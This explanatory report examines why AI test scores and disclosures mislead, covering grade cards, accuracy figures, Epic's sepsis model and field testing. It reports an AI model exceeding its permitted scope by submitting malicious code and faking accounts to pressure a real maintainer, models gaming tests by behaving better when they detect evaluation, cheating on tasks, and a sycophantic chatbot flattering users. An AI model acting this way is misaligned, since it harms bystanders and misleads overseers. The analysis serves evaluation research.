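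Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The revenue finding is still good evidence that diners responded to the grades, but higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens because they also depend on how inspectors grade. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and, according to the Transparency Policy Project, found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

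Leslie said in a UCLA press release that he thinks diners used the cards because they are easy to understand and people see them, without having to look for them, before deciding whether to go in. Diners can also walk to the restaurant next door, where a B means roughly the same thing. Placement matters even when the information is already public. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut intentions by a further 9%.

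The bank's info card lacks most of these advantages. A customer usually sees it after joining the bank, and changing banks takes far more effort than crossing the street. Another bank's score may also come from easier questions.

Leslie himself warned against copying the grades everywhere. In a 2005 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, he gave the example of US health plans, where one grade would not suit everyone because some people want the cheapest care and others the best. The plans might also try to raise their grades in ways that harm patients. Something similar seems to have happened with report cards for heart surgery, which Ho and colleagues cite as a case where disclosure did more harm than good because of how hospitals selected patients. A chatbot graded on the share of its answers that are correct could improve its grade by refusing difficult questions.

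### Do people believe an accuracy figure?

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments on what people do with a published score. Participants read about two people on a speed date and predicted whether one of them would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

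In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 1,994 participants that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in earlier tests, and gave the rest no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions. Participants who had read 90% or 95% followed the model more often than those who had read a lower figure or none.

After 20 dates, the participants learned that the model had been right 80% of the time. The model's stated accuracy still affected how often they followed it, but much less. It now explained about 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched from their own prediction to the model's, down from about 6%. A small bonus for correct predictions made no detectable difference.

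The other two experiments varied how well participants saw the model perform. When they had seen it be right only 55% of the time, stating its accuracy as 90% rather than 60% no longer made a detectable difference, though stating 90% rather than 50% still did. Participants also followed the model more when they had seen it do well, whatever its stated accuracy.

These results are encouraging for consumers who get feedback, because experience partly corrects a misleading score. The bank's customer seldom finds out which answers were wrong, so a published figure could influence her for a long time. That influence is useful if the figure is sound, but harmful if the bank chose easy questions. The experiments predate today's chatbots, whose fluent answers may affect trust differently from a yes-or-no prediction about a date.

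### Explanations and over-reliance

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations keep people from over-relying on an AI product, that is, accepting answers they should have rejected. Yin and colleagues cite experiments in which Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors found no evidence that showing people how a model worked changed how willing they were to trust its predictions. Seeing how the model worked did make people worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to read. Gagan Bansal and co-authors found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

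Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and co-authors showed this in 2023 with mazes, where some explanations let people verify the AI's route with little effort. A link to the relevant line of the price list would probably help the bank's customer more than a paragraph on how the chatbot searches documents, because she could compare the two fees in seconds. A rejected job applicant has no such list to check his ranking against.

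### What labels do to trust

Telling people only that a company used AI can lower their trust or raise their expectations, depending on the product. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people trusted others less after learning that those others had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a nationally representative UK experiment in which labels made people think content was less accurate but had few wider effects. By contrast, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that describing a tool as AI-assisted made people expect better results in a simple movement task but did not improve their results.

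If disclosure reduces trust in a company, a careful company that admits using AI may lose customers to a careless one that keeps quiet. The same problem affects more detailed disclosures. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study in which detailed notes on how a news outlet used AI led readers to check sources more often, but also reduced their trust and willingness to subscribe, even though readers had said they preferred the detail.

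A more specific warning can change what people think of a chatbot without much changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. They had instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, treating whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Participants saw either no label or one of three banners throughout the conversation.

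The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. The other two warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that this could harm relationships. Both warnings slightly reduced how much people trusted the chatbot and how objective they thought it was. But neither warning detectably weakened people's belief that they had been in the right or made them more willing to repair the relationship.

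The title slightly overstates that last result. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 reduction in perceived objectivity. The true effect could plausibly be between zero and about 0.2. A warning banner may therefore help a little, but it is clearly a poor substitute for a chatbot that flatters people less.

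### Seals and cards

A certificate had surprisingly little effect in an online experiment reported in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), although it should tell people more than a warning does. The 520 participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it an adviser should invest. One group had a human adviser. The other three had an AI adviser with either no information about its quality, a certificate from the well-known German testing organisation TÜV, or a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences.

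| AI adviser | Average trust (out of 5) | Average investment | Feeling of understanding the adviser (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality information | 3.16 | €51,700 | 2.95 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,500 | 3.16 |
| Mathematically proven | 3.04 | €56,000 | 3.30 |

Chance could easily explain the differences in trust and investment. The only clear difference was that people with the proven adviser felt they understood it better, although they had learned hardly anything about how it worked. The researchers then told half the participants that the adviser had made 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. These figures had a large effect on trust, even though participants also read that the market was partly responsible for them.

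The certificate's effect may have been weaker because the money was imaginary and because the certificate's description warned that it did not ensure the adviser worked correctly. Still, many participants gave more weight to one result, which could have been luck, than to evidence about the adviser's quality.

Well-designed cards are at least easier to use than long reports. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested a one-page card on 235 people, 105 of them members of the public. Participants read about two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognised shoppers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. They got a card for one and a report for the other, and wrote an email arguing for or against each system. Members of the public wrote better emails with the card (2.92 out of 5, compared with 1.91 with the report) and finished about a minute sooner. Seventy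 per cent of them preferred the card.

The raters did not know which emails were written using the card, but they gave marks for using the information to argue either for or against the system. The study therefore doesn't show that the card helps people reject a bad product. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also found that people valued AI labels modelled on energy labels, but it recruited participants through social media, which probably attracted people already interested in the subject. Researchers could learn more by giving people two chatbots, one of which makes twice as many mistakes as the other, and seeing whether a card leads more of them to choose the better one.

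### A correct figure can mislead

In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This means that, of the questions the model did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% instead of declining to answer. Many people would misread the figure as meaning that 59% of all the model's answers were false.

If *c* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and *h* is its hallucination rate, the share of all questions that it answers wrongly is

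*h*(1 − *c*)

If a model gets 70% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 59%, it answers about 18% of all the questions wrongly (0.59 × 0.30) and declines to answer the remaining 12%.

Ranking models by this rate can even put the one with more wrong answers first, as in this invented example.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong answers | 8% | 10% |
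| No answer | 2% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 80% | 20% |

Model A's rate is four times Model B's, yet Model A gives fewer wrong answers and far more correct ones. The rate is still useful because it shows how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, so somebody who mostly asks obscure questions might sensibly prefer Model B. But the bank's customer wants to know how often she will be told the wrong fee, so she needs the second row, from a test that used questions about fees.

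The word "accuracy" can cause similar misunderstandings. If one patient in 100 has a disease, software that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate but misses every case. A company can avoid most of these misunderstandings by reporting all the outcomes, for example "out of 100 questions, it answered 70 correctly and 18 wrongly, and declined 12".

### Three fallacies about disclosure

Shorter cards and clearer figures would not fix every problem. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three fallacies in laws that make developers disclose their training data. Lawmakers assume that the required facts serve the law's purpose, that companies will report them truthfully, and that the facts will change what people and companies do. The researchers call the resulting problems the specification, enforcement and impact gaps. All three gaps also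 apply to test results, but not equally.

A specification gap arises when the information disclosed isn't what a person wants to know. A writer may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her book, but the developer may be legally required to publish only a general summary of the data. Similarly, a bank's customer may want to know whether its AI answers questions about fees correctly, but the bank publishes a score for general knowledge. The gap is easier to close for tests than for data summaries, because the bank can test the AI on fees. Test results are also closer to what consumers care about. Shen and colleagues point out that developers can build a fair model from unrepresentative data, and that representative data doesn't guarantee a fair model.

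Advocates of AI disclosure often cite nutrition labels as a model, but US regulators have struggled to check those labels' accuracy. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up checking labels by random sampling. Training data is even harder to check, since outsiders usually can't tell from a model's answers what went into it. They can check a public chatbot's test score by asking it a few hundred questions of their own. But hiring software is as hard for them to check as training data, because they have neither the software nor the applications.

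**The impact gap** is the most serious of the three for test results. Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure has an impact only if people understand it and have a better product to switch to, and companies respond by improving. If every bank used the same underlying model with similar instructions, a customer could read all their scores without benefiting.

Companies may also respond to disclosure rules by warning too much. After the US required food companies to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, partly because over-reporting it was less risky for companies than leaving it out. AI companies can likewise protect themselves by warning that any answer may be wrong, but that warning does not help customers choose between chatbots.

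### Does it matter if consumers don't read it?

Despite much of this evidence, disclosure may still help consumers, because few of them need to read it. Most people have never read a crash-test report, but they benefit when carmakers respond to one. Journalists, business buyers, insurers and regulators can read the details, and Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for such intermediaries. Ho argues similarly that detailed restaurant inspection data lets outsiders inform diners and check the grading system.

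A small number of attentive customers may be enough to make a company improve its AI. Suppose 3% of a bank's two million customers would leave if a consumer magazine rated its chatbot badly. The bank could lose 60,000 customers, and it cannot easily tell which ones, so it has to improve the chatbot for everyone. *Digitizing Disclosure* offers some support for this, since restaurants that received an alert on Yelp were less likely to get a second one. Diners who never saw the alert may therefore have eaten in cleaner restaurants too.

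The argument depends on experts getting more than a seal or a sentence on a card. They need the questions or a good sample of them, the scoring rules, and the results for different groups. The argument also works less well for customers whose needs differ from those of the few who pay attention. If the magazine tests only in English, the bank can improve its rating without fixing its answers in Spanish.

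Disclosure is harder to make useful for people who cannot choose the product. A restaurant improves its kitchen because it fears losing diners, but an employer has no such fear about the applicants it rejects. The warehouse applicant therefore depends on the motives of whoever reads the test report.

The employer, as the buyer, may read the report carefully to learn whether the software finds good workers cheaply and whether it could lead to a lawsuit. If the software wrongly rejects older applicants but still supplies enough good younger ones, the employer may see no reason to replace it. An insurer that covers discrimination claims has a stronger reason to worry about wrongful rejections, but only of applicants who are likely to sue, and most wrongly rejected applicants never learn that they have a case. Journalists may expose a well-known employer but overlook a small warehouse.

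A patient is often in a better position. A hospital that buys software to summarise medical reports has interests besides the patient's, but its doctors have a professional duty to the patient and may see the harm when a summary is wrong. The doctors therefore have good reason to read the software's test results, and they can stop relying on it.

An audit helps job applicants most when it is read by a regulator or equality body that can demand the full results and make the employer change its software. Such a body can act for applicants who never knew that software had ranked them. New York's experience shows that publishing audits is not enough if the responsible agency mostly waits for complaints.

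## Why a tested product behaves differently in use

An equality body that reads an audit of hiring software assumes that the software will treat the next applicants as it treated those in the audit. A customer who compares two chatbots' scores makes a similar assumption. Both assumptions can be wrong even if the tests were run honestly and none of the questions had leaked into a model's training data.

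### Different hospitals, different patients

Researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the cases in a test and the cases in use. One well-documented example involves software that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US electronic health records company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model regularly gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

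The model's *sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis who set off an alert. Its *specificity* is the share of patients without sepsis who do not set one off. Both depend on the alert threshold, since lowering it catches more cases but causes more false alarms. The *AUC* (area under the curve), which does not depend on the threshold, is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who does not, so guessing would give 0.5.

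Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of only 0.63, which they reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). According to a later study from Houston, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the Michigan researchers also found that the model caught a third of sepsis cases at the standard threshold, and that 12% of its alerts were right.

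Some of this gap comes from how sepsis was defined, not from differences between patients. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise, and the two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order may come too late to help.

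*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a model's performance depends on the hospital. The study applied one definition of sepsis at four US health systems, and the AUC of Epic's original model still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

Even if sensitivity and specificity were the same everywhere, a larger share of alerts would be right where sepsis was more common, just as a larger share of approved loans were good in the group that repaid more often. Suppose the sensitivity is 33% and the specificity 83%. In a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, the model catches about 23 of the 70 cases among 1,000 patients and raises about 158 false alarms among the other 930, so 13% of its alerts are right. Among 1,000 patients on a ward where 20% have sepsis, it catches 66 of 200 cases and raises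 136 false alarms, so 33% of its alerts are right. A supplier that tested only on that ward could truthfully publish the 33% figure, which would badly mislead the first hospital.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their past records. Wong and colleagues studied it across 227,091 hospital visits and found that it beat the first version at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's figure of 0.83 to 0.86. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases still varied a lot, from 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

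MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, compared with 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. But only 20% of MetroHealth's alerts were right, compared with 26% in Oregon, because a much smaller share of its patients had sepsis. These figures also leave out some patients, including 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, because the model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count.

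The better version has not fully replaced the worse one. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Since January 2025, federal rules have required makers of certified health-record software to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they supply, including how they tested them. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping these requirements. Even if they stay, the information goes to hospitals, so a patient would have to ask which version her hospital used and how well it worked there.

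### Different users

The sepsis model takes its data from the patient's hospital record, but a chatbot depends on what people type. In a University of Oxford study of how much this matters, Andrew Bean and his co-authors gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

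When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Participants left out important symptoms, and some did not take up correct suggestions from the chatbot. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar words, and a model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

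A good model can still lead to poor results. Suppose people give the model enough information 80% of the time, it then names the right condition 85% of the time, and people pick that condition from its suggestions half the time. They end up with the right answer in 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.50 = 34% of cases. A medical exam measures only the model's 85% accuracy, and raising that to 95% would increase the share of right answers only to 38%.

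The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, so they were a poor substitute. This is a problem for testing firms, because simulating conversations is much cheaper than recruiting volunteers.

The three models are now old, and a newer one might ask better follow-up questions. The participants were also healthy people reading about symptoms. Someone in pain would know more about the pain but might be too frightened to describe it well. Still, a higher score on medical questions would not by itself show that the problem has gone away.

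The bank's customer could run into a milder version of it. If she asks about "using my card in Spain" without saying she plans to withdraw cash, the chatbot may correctly quote the fee for purchases. A tester who wrote "What is the fee for a cash withdrawal abroad?" would not see this failure.

### An update that passed its tests

A developer can also change a product without changing its name. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this version came to be released.

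The company had tested the update in several ways. It did well on the company's standard test sets, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. Staff also spent time talking to the model, and a small number of real users tried it in a comparison with the existing version (an A/B test) and seemed to like it.

No test that could have held up the release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test scores and the users' reactions. It later said this was "the wrong call".

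Users' reactions were a particularly bad guide because people often enjoy flattery. If an update pleased 900 out of 1,000 users a little more and encouraged five to stop taking their medicine, the average rating would go up. People's liking for flattery may also have made this update more flattering, because OpenAI had started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. The company's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause the problem. If so, testing each change separately would not have been enough.

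OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for flattery before future releases and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to delay them.

A consumer who looked up a test of "GPT-4o" that weekend could have found accurate results for an earlier version that behaved quite differently from the one in use. OpenAI had made five major updates under that name in less than a year. It did not announce this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A company can make the same mistake when deciding whether an upgrade is minor enough to leave its info card unchanged.

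### Different settings and longer conversations

OpenAI's Sunday-night repair also shows how much a model's instructions can matter, since the company improved ChatGPT's behaviour without retraining the model. A bank could make its chatbot worse just as quickly by telling it to sound friendlier, adding a filter, or giving it a tool to search customers' accounts. Ten features that the bank can switch on or off produce 1,024 possible combinations, and no bank will test them all.

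Personal settings also change how a product behaves. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier chats sometimes made the flattery worse, although the company had no evidence that this happened broadly. A tester with a new account would have missed the effect.

Testers sometimes choose a riskier configuration on purpose. To find out what advanced models can do, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran hacking tests in July 2026 with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. One of the models tested, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In one run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code.

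Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The result shows behaviour that safeguards need to prevent, but the rate does not apply to Anthropic's general-release products. Those products have cybersecurity safeguards that the test had switched off, and few users ask for anything like a hacking challenge.

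Conversation length can matter as much as settings. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. The company said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages might give an answer that breaks its own rules. A test of single questions cannot detect this weakening.

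Like long tasks for agents, long conversations give a chatbot more chances to go wrong, even if its safeguards don't weaken. They also worsen ordinary performance. Philippe Laban and his co-authors reported in 2025 that language models did 39% worse on average when simulated users revealed a task bit by bit over several messages instead of all at once. The models tended to guess too early and then stick to their guess.

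In long tasks, software often replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, because a model can take in only so much text. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited such a summary after the July incident to see what would stop the attack. They made up to 16 edits, each adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue the task in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

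After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm, although the size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

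A tester who only asked the models questions would therefore have judged their behaviour much too favourably. Similarly, a shopping agent could explain its spending limit correctly and then exceed it forty steps into a task.

### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The term does not imply consciousness. A model's output depends on its input, and a test may contain cues that ordinary use lacks, such as invented company names or an unusually easy opportunity to misbehave. If the model behaves better when it picks up these cues, its score will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

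Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Let *m* be how often it misbehaves in those runs and *u* how often it misbehaves in the others. The test will report a misbehaviour rate of

*am* + (1 − *a*)*u*

Suppose two models both misbehave 10% of the time when they don't recognise a test and 1% of the time when they do. The older model recognises 20% of tests, so its reported rate is 8.2%. The newer one recognises 80%, so its reported rate is 2.8%. If neither mistakes ordinary use for a test, both will misbehave 10% of the time in use, even though the newer model's reported rate is about a third of the older one's.

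In AISI's follow-up work, newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 but more often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the good results of one of these models, Opus 5.5. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of some results because it recognised the simulation too often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

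Chinese models have this problem as well as American ones. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the firm Neo Research found evaluation awareness in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't gives only weak evidence of cause, because the runs may differ in other ways. A stronger method changes only what the model is told about the test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

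| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less in both conditions, so part of the improvement is real. But a tester who included the line would have concluded that Fable 5.2 cheats about an eighth as often as its predecessor, when without the line it cheats more than half as often. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

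Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they compared did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar situations in real use. The tests covered how agents respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task.

Hsu and Arnesen suggest that wrong guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. For example, an agent that mistakes a blocked file for a test of persistence might look for a way round the block. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse. This may fit with peralice's experiment, because the added line also revealed that the benchmark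 was about behaviour.

Given these findings, evaluators cannot correct for evaluation awareness by lowering every good score by a fixed amount. The findings also complicate Järviniemi and colleagues' advice to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model has remarked that the situation is simulated. Their reason is still a good one, because models can also mistake real situations for simulations, as Mythos 5 did in the July incident when it treated real people as characters in the exercise.

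Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or read a model's reasoning for signs that it is treating the scenario as a test. Neither method is certain to work, because a model can respond to a cue without mentioning it in its reasoning. UK AISI warned in April 2026 that it could not rule out evaluation awareness as an explanation for good results in tests of whether models would undermine safety research.

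For many consumer questions, though, evaluation awareness matters little. A chatbot without the current price list can't quote the right fee, whether or not it recognises a test, and a test question about fees looks much like a real one. Evaluation awareness matters more when testing conduct, such as whether an agent cheats, hides a mistake or ignores a restriction.

### Testing with real users

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise the official laboratory test and reduce their emissions during it. Researchers found much higher emissions when they measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. Measuring a language model's behaviour in everyday use can be useful in the same way, even if nobody programmed the model to recognise tests.

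The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried something similar in its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. In *model testing*, testers check whether an application can do what its developer claims. In *red teaming*, they try to break its safeguards, and in *field testing*, they examine what happens when people use it normally.

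Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that an application should not reveal.

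NIST used a few fixed prompts for model testing, only three of them for the television task. Field testers received a goal, such as planning a meal that suited their diet, and chatted until they felt they had what they needed. They filled in a questionnaire, and trained annotators marked the conversations. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier.

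| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B: television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

From the model tests alone, a reader would have expected the trip planner to cause ordinary users hardly any trouble and the meal planner to cause a lot. In field testing, the trip planner's score was more than three times as high as in the model tests, while the meal planner's was less than half as high. NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because each did a different task.

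Some of the differences within each row come from the scoring. For instance, field scores include users' opinions and model testing scores do not. On whether the application broke its rules about what to reveal or withhold, the trip planner scored almost the same in model testing (3.00) and field testing (3.42). The meal planner still did much better in the field, with 2.50 against 5.33. The fixed prompts may have been harder than ordinary requests. One was a request for burgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

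Real users do not notice every problem. In the questionnaire item on spoilers, the television guide got a risk score of zero, yet the annotators gave it 3.26 for breaking its rules. The two questions differ slightly because withholding harmless information also counts as breaking the rules. But someone who hasn't watched a series may not recognise a spoiler, just as the bank's customer may not recognise a wrong fee. Across all the tests, even the annotators could not tell whether an application had broken its rules in 111 of the 741 judgements in which they considered the question.

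ARIA's field tests also differ from normal use, and NIST describes their conditions as "pseudo-real world". The testers followed instructions and did not have to act on the meal or travel advice they were given. Such a session would not show how an application behaves after months of conversation or after its next update. Consumers could not have used the example scores to choose a product, because NIST published them without naming the applications. ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, and is partly meant to develop better methods.

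Field tests also need to measure the right thing. OpenAI tested the flattering GPT-4o with real users in their own conversations, which is more realistic than anything in ARIA, but the trial recorded whether they liked the answers. The Oxford researchers could detect failures because doctors had worked out the right answers beforehand.

Using a product in a hospital can change the results of its test. An alert from Epic's model might prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and Wong and colleagues used these orders to help identify sepsis. Some false alarms could therefore have counted as correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small.

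Hospitals can avoid this problem by running new software silently, so that it scores real patients but staff do not see the scores. Before anyone relies on the software, they can compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. The warehouse employer could test its software the same way. The software would rank applicants while recruiters chose without seeing the ranking, and an auditor could check how the software and the recruiters each treated older applicants. To find out whether the software was wrong about the people it ranked lowest, the employer would have to hire some of them and see how they did.

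## Checks after release and penalties for false claims

A silent trial ends when the hospital or employer starts relying on the software. After that, a company can find new faults only by checking the product in use. Outsiders learn of these faults mainly from incident reports or when a regulator challenges the company's advertising.

### Monitoring a product in use

Monitoring starts with logs. For each conversation, the bank might record the question, the answer, whether the customer flagged the answer or asked for a human, and which versions of the model, instructions and price list were in use. Without the version numbers, staff could see that errors rose in March but not which change caused them. The logs also contain details of customers' finances, so the bank has to limit who can read them. Under the EU's AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep their logs for at least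 six months, and providers will need a plan for collecting data on how their systems perform in use.

A re-test should follow any significant change to the product, a jump in complaints, a wave of questions on a subject the original test left out, or a rising failure rate in a sample of real answers. OpenAI noticed within days that its GPT-4o update had made the model too flattering, a fault users could recognize from the answers alone. Customers can't spot a wrong fee that way, so the bank has to check a random sample of answers against the price list.

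Suppose the chatbot gets 1% of fee answers wrong, and a change to its instructions raises this to 2%. In a sample of 100 answers, staff would expect one mistake before the change and two after it, and they could not tell that difference from chance. The bank therefore needs a larger sample and an alarm threshold that an unchanged chatbot would seldom reach. In this table, a chatbot that still fails 1% of the time sets off the alarm in at most about 5% of samples.

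| Conversations checked (one fee answer each) | Failures expected at 1% | Failures expected at 2% | Failures that set off the alarm | Chance of noticing the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 4 or more | 14% |
| 300 | 3 | 6 | 7 or more | 39% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 or more | 85% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 40 | 29 or more | 97% |

The bank needs to check about 1,000 conversations for a good chance of noticing the change, which takes 20 days if staff check 50 a day. In that time, a chatbot that answers 10,000 fee questions a day would give about 2,000 extra wrong answers. The figures in the table also apply only if the bank knows that the old failure rate was 1%. If it has only an estimate from an earlier sample, it needs about 1,800 conversations from before the change and 1,800 from after it for an 80% chance of noticing.

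A machine judge is more useful here than in a one-off test. The judge in the earlier example, which wrongly flagged 5% of good answers, would report only a slightly higher failure rate after the change, but the rise would be real. Checking about 6,200 conversations would give an 80% chance of detecting it, and software can do that quickly. The comparison becomes unreliable if the bank replaces the judge at the same time, or if the new instructions make answers longer and the judge favours long answers.

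Usually only the company sees the results. The bank might find the fault, correct it and never tell the customers who had relied on a wrong fee.

### Who has to report an incident

Some rules require companies to tell the authorities about serious failures. They differ in who must report, how quickly, and how much the public learns.

| System | Who reports | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
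| US crash reports for automated driving and driver assistance | Manufacturers and operators | Five days for the most serious crashes | Data on each crash, with some redactions |
| US adverse-event reports for medical devices, including AI | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, five working days in urgent cases | A searchable database, with some redactions |
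| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and two for the most widespread incidents | No reports, unless authorities choose to publish them |
| California's frontier-model law | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers | None | Everything the volunteers accept |

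The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so hiring software that discriminates could qualify even if nobody is physically hurt. But the duty to report these incidents, like the Act's other high-risk duties, probably won't apply to hiring software before December 2027. California's reporting duty covers extreme events, such as someone being hurt because a developer lost control of a model. None of the official reporting systems would normally cover a bank chatbot that quotes the wrong fee.

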